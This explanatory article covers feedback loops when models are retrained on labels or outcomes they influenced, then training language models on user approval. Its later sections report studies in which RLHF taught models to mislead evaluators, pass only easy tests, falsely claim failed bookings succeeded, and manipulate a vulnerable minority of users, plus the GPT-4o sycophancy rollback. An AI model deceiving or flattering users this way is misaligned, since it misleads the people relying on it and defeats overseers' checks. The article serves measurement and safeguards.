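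In an experiment with medical images, neural networks inherited most, but not all, of the bias in people's labels. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, recruited 290 users of a crowdsourcing app to look for blasts, a type of cancerous cell, in pictures of white blood cells. One picture in five showed a blast. Among people who answered yes or no and practised on pictures with the same one-in-five proportion, the typical participant missed more than a third of the blasts. Combining nine answers per picture reduced the miss rate to 28%. Neural networks trained on the combined labels missed 24% of the blasts in new pictures. The participants did not see any model's answers, so the experiment covers only one pass through the feedback loop.

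Adding reviewers does not reliably remove shared mistakes. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts. The average student missed 51% of the blasts, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If reviewers' answers are independent, three who each catch 60% of errors will catch about 65% by majority vote, but three who each catch 40% will catch only about 35%.

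The researchers asked participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, then adjusted the combined answers using pictures with known true labels. This cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Giving people feedback on an equal mix of blasts and other cells also reduced misses but increased false alarms.

An interface that directs reviewers' attention can make them more likely to miss the same errors. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes an interface that shows reviewers where a model is unsure about the position of objects in an image. Corrected labels could improve the model's uncertainty estimates, which would then direct reviewers better in the next round. But the paper warns that reviewers may stop inspecting whatever the model marks as certain. The model's confident mistakes would then enter the training data in every round.

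### Loops that change labels and loops that change outcomes

Accepting the invented chair invoice put a wrong label in the log but did not change what the firm had ordered. Anyone can still compare the two documents. In other systems, acting on a prediction changes the event the model was meant to predict.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews research on such effects. It builds on the 2023 classification of feedback loops and distinguishes six types, several of which may occur in one system. Lending is a convenient example because all six could affect it.

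| Type of loop | What a decision changes | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which groups appear in later data | People from a group that banks often refuse stop applying |
| Individual | A person's own characteristics | A loan pays for training that raises the borrower's income |
| Feature | A recorded value that the model uses | A new loan changes the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which examples or labels are available for training | The bank learns only whether approved borrowers repay |
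| Outcome | The event being predicted | A high interest rate makes the borrower default |
| Adversarial | How people present themselves | Applicants learn what the model rewards and adjust their forms |

The invoice loop is a model loop because the model's earlier answers affect the labels. The selective-labels problem, where decisions determine which labels exist, is also a model loop.

In an outcome loop, a prediction can help cause or prevent the event it predicts. A predicted default is self-fulfilling if the lender responds with a high interest rate that causes the borrower to default. A prediction that patients will return to the hospital can be self-negating. If the hospital follows up with the patients a model flags, some of them will stay well, and the records will make the warnings look mistaken.

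Which remedies can work depends on whether a label is wrong or someone's response to the model changed the outcome. An auditor can correct a wrong label on an invoice months later, but once a doctor has acted on a warning, no auditor can establish what would have happened to the patient without the warning.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. A model used data from the first 48 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die. The simulation assumed that when the model wrongly predicted death and doctors trusted it, the patient would receive palliative care instead of treatment and die, so it changed the patient's label from survival to death before the next update.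 Although this scenario changes the patient's actual outcome, the calculation would be the same if staff had only copied the wrong prediction into the record.

Without this feedback, a model updated every year ranked patients by risk better than one trained only on records from 1996 and 1997, but with the feedback, the older model did better. Developers normally keep a model current by updating it, so they face a difficult choice.

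AUC, the usual summary score, could hide the damage. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. In one version of the simulation, AUC stayed about the same over 50 updates while the false positive rate, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, kept rising from 20%. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but increasing numbers of survivors scored above the cut-off for predicting death. The researchers could see this because their test patients had unaltered labels, which a hospital in such a loop would not have for its new patients.

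Adam and colleagues varied the share of the model's predictions that clinicians adopted, from 50% to 100%, and the false positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians adopted fewer. How often the clinicians themselves raised false alarms made little difference. Reducing clinicians' trust as the model's false positive rate rose helped with one kind of model but not with another. In all these versions, clinicians followed the model at random, regardless of how convincing its mistakes were. Real reviewers probably follow the most plausible mistakes, which would make the errors in the labels more systematic.

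A later study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined what developers can control, including the model's cut-off. Most of its simulations assumed the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a label. On the intensive-care data, the cut-off with the best initial F1 score gave a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter cut-off gave a rate of 9% and a slightly lower initial F1 score, but performed better on average after the first few years.

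The study also tested a milder case, in which reviewers caught some of the false positives. One model started with a false positive rate of 20%, but only half of its false positives, chosen at random, became labels. Another started with a rate of 10%, and all of its false positives became labels. Both began with about the same number of wrong labels, yet the first model deteriorated considerably less. Adam and colleagues explain that random correction removes mistakes of every kind, whereas a stricter cut-off removes only borderline ones. Imperfect reviewers can therefore protect a model fairly well if the mistakes they miss are random.

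When wrong labels were common, they harmed larger networks more than simple models, because the larger networks could fit the mistakes more closely. Standard techniques for preventing overfitting reduced the harm, while discarding old data increased it. In a test on income data, frequent updates did no detectable extra damage if the developers kept all earlier data, including the original labels from before deployment, but did much more harm than rare updates if they kept only a sliding window of recent data.

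Cleaning the labels afterwards was difficult. Adam and colleagues tried three methods of finding wrong labels. On the income data, all three beat chance when the wrong labels were random, but they did less well when the model had caused the errors. On a set of credit records, none of them found the model's mistakes better than chance. This makes sense, because a label that came from the model matches what the model would predict.

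### When acting on a prediction prevents the outcome

A useful warning system creates the opposite problem. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score for emergency hospital admissions that identifies a drug as dangerous. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug, so fewer of them are admitted. If developers then fit a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions, the drug will seem safer than it is.

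Repeated updates could go wrong in a hypothetical group of patients who have a 30% risk of admission without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Doctors treat anyone who scores above 20%. The first score is 30%, so doctors treat the group. Developers fit the second score to the treated patients and get 10%, so doctors stop treating them. The third score, fitted to untreated patients, is 30% again. Each score is accurate for the patients in its training data, but doctors change treatment in response to it, so it is wrong for the patients they use it on.

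Liley and colleagues prove that this kind of oscillation can continue indefinitely when outcomes respond strongly to the score. When the response is weaker, the scores settle. Suppose instead that each extra percentage point in the score leads doctors to do enough to lower the risk by half a point. The scores will run 30%, 15%, 22.5% and so on, towards 20%. At 20%, the score correctly predicts what happens after doctors respond to it, but anyone who reads it as the risk without treatment, which is still 30%, will underestimate the danger by a third. A settled score also doesn't necessarily direct limited resources to the right patients. The researchers also prove that observed performance can get worse between updates even if the model-fitting method improves.

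Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to estimate the possible damage. They simulated a deployed model, changed some patients' outcomes to reflect successful interventions, and trained the next model on the altered records. They call each change a label inversion.

In one simulation, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. Even when only 5% of its correct warnings saved a life, a single retraining lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors whom the model correctly rated safe fell from 44% to 27%. The simulation also assumed that a small share of patients whom the model had rightly rated safe died through neglect, so their labels changed from survival to death, the reverse of the change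 for saved patients. The researchers kept outcomes altered earlier in the simulation when they scored the model, which may also explain part of the drop.

A model's success can also affect the training data of other models. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, which in turn prevented some deaths. This made the patient records misleading as training data for a new mortality model, even though no hospital had ever used the mortality model. The harm was smaller than in the retraining simulation.

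St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, which warns staff when a patient on a medical ward may be deteriorating, since October 2020. Before deciding whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts through staff surveys and patient charts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*). Clinicians said they had already expected 36 alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Alerts they agreed with were more likely to lead to action.

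The researchers then simulated retraining with rates based on these observations. In the version closest to the hospital's experience, warnings prevented the outcome in roughly 10% of cases. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger loss at half that rate of prevention, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model, the patients and how researchers run the simulation. The Toronto team did not retrain the live system, and it is hard to judge from patient charts how often an alert prevents harm.

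### When retraining helps

Retraining can clearly improve a model when its answers do not affect its labels. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that uses information from emergency triage to predict which patients the hospital will admit. The original model, trained on data from 2016 and 2017, had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years. Retraining it every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further benefit, with an average of 0.892.

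In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, retraining mainly improved the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. The Brier score, an average squared error for which lower is better, was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 without retraining. Both studies simulated the models' use on past records, so no doctor could have acted on the predictions. Once a hospital uses such a model to decide whom to admit, the same retraining schedule could have different effects.

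Even a score that influences people can sometimes be updated safely. Liley and colleagues accept simple retraining if a score only informs patients of their prospects and leads to no intervention. Simple retraining may also be acceptable if the scores stabilize and the developers only want to predict accurately what happens after people respond to them.

A steady supply of independent human labels can limit a loop through labels. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that train on a mixture of people's labels and their predecessors' answers. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the latest model labels *k*. Suppose that a model trained on any such mixture differs in bias from its training data by at most δ, and that this difference does not grow as the data accumulate. The bias can then never exceed the original human labels' bias by more than

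(*m* + *k*) ÷ *m* × δ

Bias here can be any average of interest, such as the share of invoices for which a model's answer is yes. If the invented firm's models added at most one percentage point to that share, and people labelled a fifth of the new examples independently, the total increase could not exceed five points, or two points if people labelled half. Reviewed answers would not count towards *m*, because the reviewers saw the model's answer first.

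The size of δ depends partly on how a model labels ambiguous cases. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of health workers who could be doctors or nurses, in a dataset where two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always chooses the likelier label will label every such picture "nurse", and the next model will train on data with an even higher share of "nurse" labels. A model that chooses "nurse" two thirds of the time would preserve the original proportions, though it would make more mistakes on individual pictures.

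Their experiments included a stable case and an unstable one. The stable case used pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when they labelled half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the benefit of more data outweighed the harm from the mistakes in it.

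The other collection contained pictures of activities such as cooking. Among activities in which 60 to 80% of the people were labelled female, about 70% of the labels overall were female, but the first model already predicted female 90% of the time. With this initial 20-point difference, the formula allowed any result up to 100%. After 16 rounds, models that had labelled 80% of the new pictures predicted female 97% of the time, and models that had labelled half predicted it 95% of the time. More human labels made little difference for these pictures because the model distorted its training data so much in each round.

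### Safeguards and their costs

The hypothetical firm's best protection is a random sample of blind labels, which could show that reviewers always miss goods priced by the dozen. Adding these labels to the training data would not be enough to correct the model. If a fifth of the dozen-priced invoices had correct blind labels and the rest had the reviewers' wrong ones, a model that learned the more common label would still be wrong. The firm would have to relabel all the dozen-priced invoices or leave the doubtful labels out of the training data.

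Blind labelling takes time, and in medicine it also interrupts care. Adam and colleagues suggest asking clinicians, for a random fraction of patients, for their opinion just before and just after they see the model's prediction. The difference between the two opinions would show how much the model influences clinicians.

For outcome loops, the equivalent is a random group of cases for which nobody computes a score. Liley and colleagues point out that this hold-out group works like a clinical trial and shows both the risk without the model and the effect of using it. But its members lose any benefit from the model, which a hospital would find hard to justify if its warning system probably saves lives. Liley and colleagues also suggest modeling the interventions explicitly, which requires detailed data about what doctors did, or specifying how staff must respond to each score, which could bring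 the procedure under medical-device rules.

Another safeguard is to record which labels a model could have influenced. The invented log should include whether the reviewer saw the model's answer, along with the answer itself and the model's version. Vaid and colleagues want hospital software to record when a clinician acts on a prediction. They warn that adding this tracking might require hospitals to stop using a model until better software is available.

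Developers can use these records to leave out suspect labels, but this has drawbacks too. In the first study by Adam and colleagues, the best remedy was to drop every new patient whom the model had predicted would die. Dropping only the patients with the least certain predictions worked worse than dropping some at random. Dropping all patients with positive predictions also discards many correct labels and makes rare outcomes even rarer in the data. Vaid and colleagues found that neither removing the affected patients nor identifying them in the model's input fully restored performance.

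If the invoice firm distrusted its acceptances and trained only on the 330 changes, every label would contradict the old model. The new model could then learn to reverse the old model's answers, including the right ones. The firm also needs examples of answers the old model got right, preferably ones that someone has checked carefully.

The firm must also separate the corrections it uses for training from those it uses for scoring. Otherwise, a new model may score well because it has memorised the answers. The firm could randomly assign a fifth of its reviewed invoices to scoring when they enter the log, keeping all copies and near-identical invoices in the same set. This would take about 66 of the 330 corrections out of training each month. Even with this separation, labels influenced by the old model still inflate scores, so final comparisons need blind labels.

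Recorded labels can become almost useless for measuring progress if people follow a model closely. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes conditions under which the gap between a model's predictions and the recorded answers shrinks towards zero because the data come to match the model, whether or not the model is right. Adam and colleagues suggest using the same effect to detect feedback. If a model's answers suddenly agree with the recorded positives more often after deployment, that may be a sign of feedback, although the cases might also have been easier.

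A fixed test set, labelled blind and never used for training, lets the firm compare model versions consistently. The set becomes less representative as suppliers and products change, and repeated use gradually favours models that happen to suit its invoices. The firm could therefore add a new blind sample every few months and report results on the old and new parts separately. Keeping these cases out of training may be the hardest rule to follow, since their labels are the best the firm has.

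### Testing an update before release

A higher score on a good test set can still be luck, especially if developers tried many versions and kept the best one. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured how often this happens when a simple rule accepts any update that improves the score on the data used to choose it. Across five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5 to 25.6% of accepted updates were no better than the old model on data set aside from the start. The share was 38 to 64% among updates that had seemed to gain half a percentage point or less, but 0 to 4% among those that had seemed to gain more than two points.

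BRIDGE is a stricter acceptance test that needs no extra labels. It divides the available labelled cases into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It also recalculates the gain on thousands of random resamples of the test results. An update passes only if the fifth percentile of these gains is above a set minimum. This reduced false improvements to between 0 and 1.7% of accepted updates. The test will also reject some real but small improvements, so a firm that uses it will update its model less often.

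Suppose the invented firm compares its current model with one new version on 500 blind-labelled invoices that were not used to choose that version. The new version fixes 40 errors and makes 28 new ones, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. The fifth percentile of that gain is below zero, at about −0.3 points, so the firm should keep the current model for now or label more invoices. It should also look at the 28 new errors, because a version that is more accurate on average might still fail on one supplier's invoices or on the largest payments.

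The test's result depends on its labels. Sunaryono assumes the available labels are correct and aims to prevent mistakes that come from choosing and judging a model on the same data. If the firm ran BRIDGE on its reviewers' answers, it would accept Model A, which repeats the errors that reviewers missed, and reject the equally accurate Model B.

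## Training language models on user approval

The safeguards for retraining all rely on labels that record the correct answer. A chatbot's advice seldom has such a label, so developers also train language models on people's opinions of the models' answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF starts with a model that has already learned to imitate example answers. People compare two of its answers to the same request and choose the better one, or give single answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements by giving each answer a score. In the standard version for comparisons, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

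1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People never see most of these answers.

Corrected labels give a model answers to copy, whereas a rating only records how much someone liked the model's answer. Training on ratings reinforces whatever raises the score, which can include new kinds of error that the raters can't see.

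Suppose the hypothetical firm's model also writes a short explanation of each answer, and the firm trains it on whether clerks accept the result. With an error rate *e*, a catch rate *s* and an overcorrection rate *f*, the share of outputs that clerks accept is

approval = (1 − *f*) × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*) × *e*

For the invented review queue, this gives an approval rate of 83.5%. The model could raise approval to 93.5% by cutting its error rate from 25% to about 8%. It could also make just as many errors but explain them so well that clerks caught only 20% of them instead of 60%. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn. The catch rate was fixed in the earlier formula for repeated retraining, but training on approval can lower it.

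### Approval before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness on the same outputs. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

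The researchers trained one version of the reading model on judgements of similar arguments and another on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Change after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
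|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that evaluators approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators worked as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF. But the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests the evaluators wrote.

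The reading results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened texts lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the text, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

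They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so the corrected model might still have become more persuasive when it was wrong.

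*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that many developers shorten texts during training and that withholding the text from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check long documents. The experiment is therefore relevant to a firm whose clerks see the model's explanation but have to look up the order in another system, but less relevant to developers whose raters can check the facts. The programming result has held up better. Although the training software also shortened about a third of the programming problems, the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

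### Training on users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and regard user ratings as more dangerous than those from paid annotators. Carroll had already studied that danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

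The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In one, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It also learned to endorse extreme political views and to nudge undecided users towards harmful choices. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

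In another version of the therapy test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Williams and colleagues showed that a small group's ratings can change how a model treats that group without affecting the model's average scores much. They designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study doesn't measure how often real users reward it.

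In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

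Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, although measuring whether users like a model can't reveal a fault that they like. It later called the decision to release "the wrong call".

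OpenAI's early assessment of its own update does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can also worsen sycophancy in some cases.

### Sycophancy in newer models

More recent studies confirm that people can prefer a less accurate assistant, but suggest that approval is only one cause of sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. Without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views on language research 71.7% of the time, whereas a neutral model would agree about half the time. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced this to 54.8%.

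The accuracy-first version also did better when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, ending with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for one told to agree with users. Without this pressure, all the versions were about equally accurate.

But people liked the accuracy-first version less. In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful. The two versions also differed in tone, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first one disagreed with them. The versions told to be agreeable scored no better than the ordinary one.

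*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined pairs of answers from three collections of training data to see whether people had preferred the one that agreed more with the user. In one collection, the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values.

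Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 14.2 points when users made correct factual claims, but 23.4 points when they made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such mistaken claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preferences favour agreement only weakly and unevenly. They did not train models on the three collections, so it remains unclear how much training would amplify the preference.

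Models now differ greatly in how often they agree when they shouldn't. The Meta researchers wrote 3,298 messages in which a user makes a wrong, contested or unverifiable claim, and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus. The models wrongly went along with the claim in 0.18% to 47.88% of their replies. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers designed the messages to invite agreement, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

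Sycophancy can also begin before any training on preferences. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from the earliest stage of training to release. Even the base models, which had only learned to predict text, leaned towards an answer suggested in the question. They leaned further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as almost always wrong.

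Base models, however, mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. In the Tülu 3 models, the rate was highest after training on example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models, it rose at every stage. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less likely to abandon correct answers, depending on the data and the method. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that answer without reasoning first, so the pattern may differ in the largest current models.

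### Better raters and better rewards

If raters approve errors because they can't see them, more information should help. The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues supports this, since accuracy reached 72% with the full texts and stayed near chance without them. But the rater was a reward model, and the language model also received the full texts, so better ratings may not explain the whole gain.

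AI can also help raters or overrule them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced the harm but did not reliably prevent it. In the booking test, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. These examples did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

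Replacing human raters with an automated judge moves the problem into the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of these instructions rewarded agreement outright, for example by telling the judge to favour answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They picked 20 values likely to cause this problem and trained a small model on each. On average, these models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, a modest but consistent increase over the 36.9% measured when the instructions favoured the opposite value.

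Other proposals have models help human raters by writing critiques or test cases, or by debating each other in front of them. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested this help on errors that easily mislead people, which matter most here.

Where software can check an answer, developers can leave approval out of the reward. Wen and colleagues retrained their models with rewards for correct answers and for programs that passed every available test. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the original training. The original programming reward was also automatic, but it used only two easy tests, and the model learned to pass those without writing better programs. How well an automatic reward works therefore depends on how much of the task its checks cover. The invented firm could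 use software to check quantities against the order, but not to check whether a vague description refers to the right product.

A fourth approach is to wait for the outcome before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers. They scored each purchase by what the shopper actually got:

- buying nothing scored 0
- buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1
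- buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

A shopper who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 would therefore score 0.8. When shoppers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but their average score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had the required 8K resolution when none did. When shoppers saw a simulation of what they would receive before rating the chatbot, training raised both their satisfaction and their average score, which ended above zero.

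The method works because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product. The shopper may still believe a false claim and buy the television, but rates the chatbot only after learning that the claim was false. A language model played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes in the main experiments, but Liang and colleagues also report better purchases and higher satisfaction in a study with real participants.

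After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people eventually discover that advice was bad, but it will help less when they never do. If the invented firm asked clerks to rate the model's answers a month later, they still wouldn't know about most overpayments, so the firm would have to base the delayed ratings on delivery records.

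### Tracking approval and correctness together

Developers have to measure approval and correctness on the same cases to detect whether a model is learning to please its raters instead of answering correctly. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on one set of tasks and approval on another, so they could not tell whether people would have preferred a wrong answer to a right one. OpenAI's trial measured approval but had no adequate measure of sycophancy.

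The hypothetical firm could take 400 random invoices from the review queue and have auditors establish the right answers from the documents alone, since a model's persuasive explanation can mislead auditors as well as clerks. It would then run the model versions from before and after approval training on all 400. Clerks would judge the outputs without knowing which version produced them, and no clerk would see the same invoice twice.

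| Invented example: 400 invoices | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 294 | 294 |
| Right and rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong and approved | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong and rejected | 60 | 20 |
| Approval | 334 of 400 = 83.5% | 374 of 400 = 93.5% |
| Correctness | 300 of 400 = 75% | 300 of 400 = 75% |
| Wrong answers that clerks approved | 40 of 100 = 40% | 80 of 100 = 80% |

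Approval rose by ten points, entirely from wrong answers. The increase in the last row is 40 points, with a margin of about 12, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The firm should not release the new version, even though its clerks prefer it.

A rise in that row doesn't always mean a model has become more persuasive. If training fixes the obvious errors, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and clerks will approve a larger share of them. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If both invented versions were wrong on the same 70 invoices, and clerks approved 28 of the old version's wrong answers and 56 of the new one's, the loss of easier errors could not explain the increase.

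Developers can test sycophancy in open-ended conversation with claims whose truth they already know, but they need to include correct claims as well as mistaken ones. The Meta researchers' messages contained no claims marked as correct, so a model that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect score. Yao and colleagues found that later training made models hold their answers more firmly, which helps them keep right answers under pressure but also makes their wrong answers harder to correct. A fair test therefore also measures how often a model accepts a correction when the user is right.

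Averages can still hide harm to a small group. If 2% of a chatbot's users rewarded bad advice, as in the test by Williams and colleagues, a random sample of 400 conversations would include about eight of theirs. Harmful answers in all of these would lower overall correctness by at most two percentage points, which the developer could easily attribute to chance. The developer should therefore sample extra conversations from groups that might be vulnerable, such as people asking for emotional support, and from users who give unusually high ratings. These extra cases need smaller weights in any overall estimate, as in the invoice audit. They should also come from the same kinds of conversation that supplied the training ratings, because a general test may never trigger behaviour that the model learned to show only to certain users.
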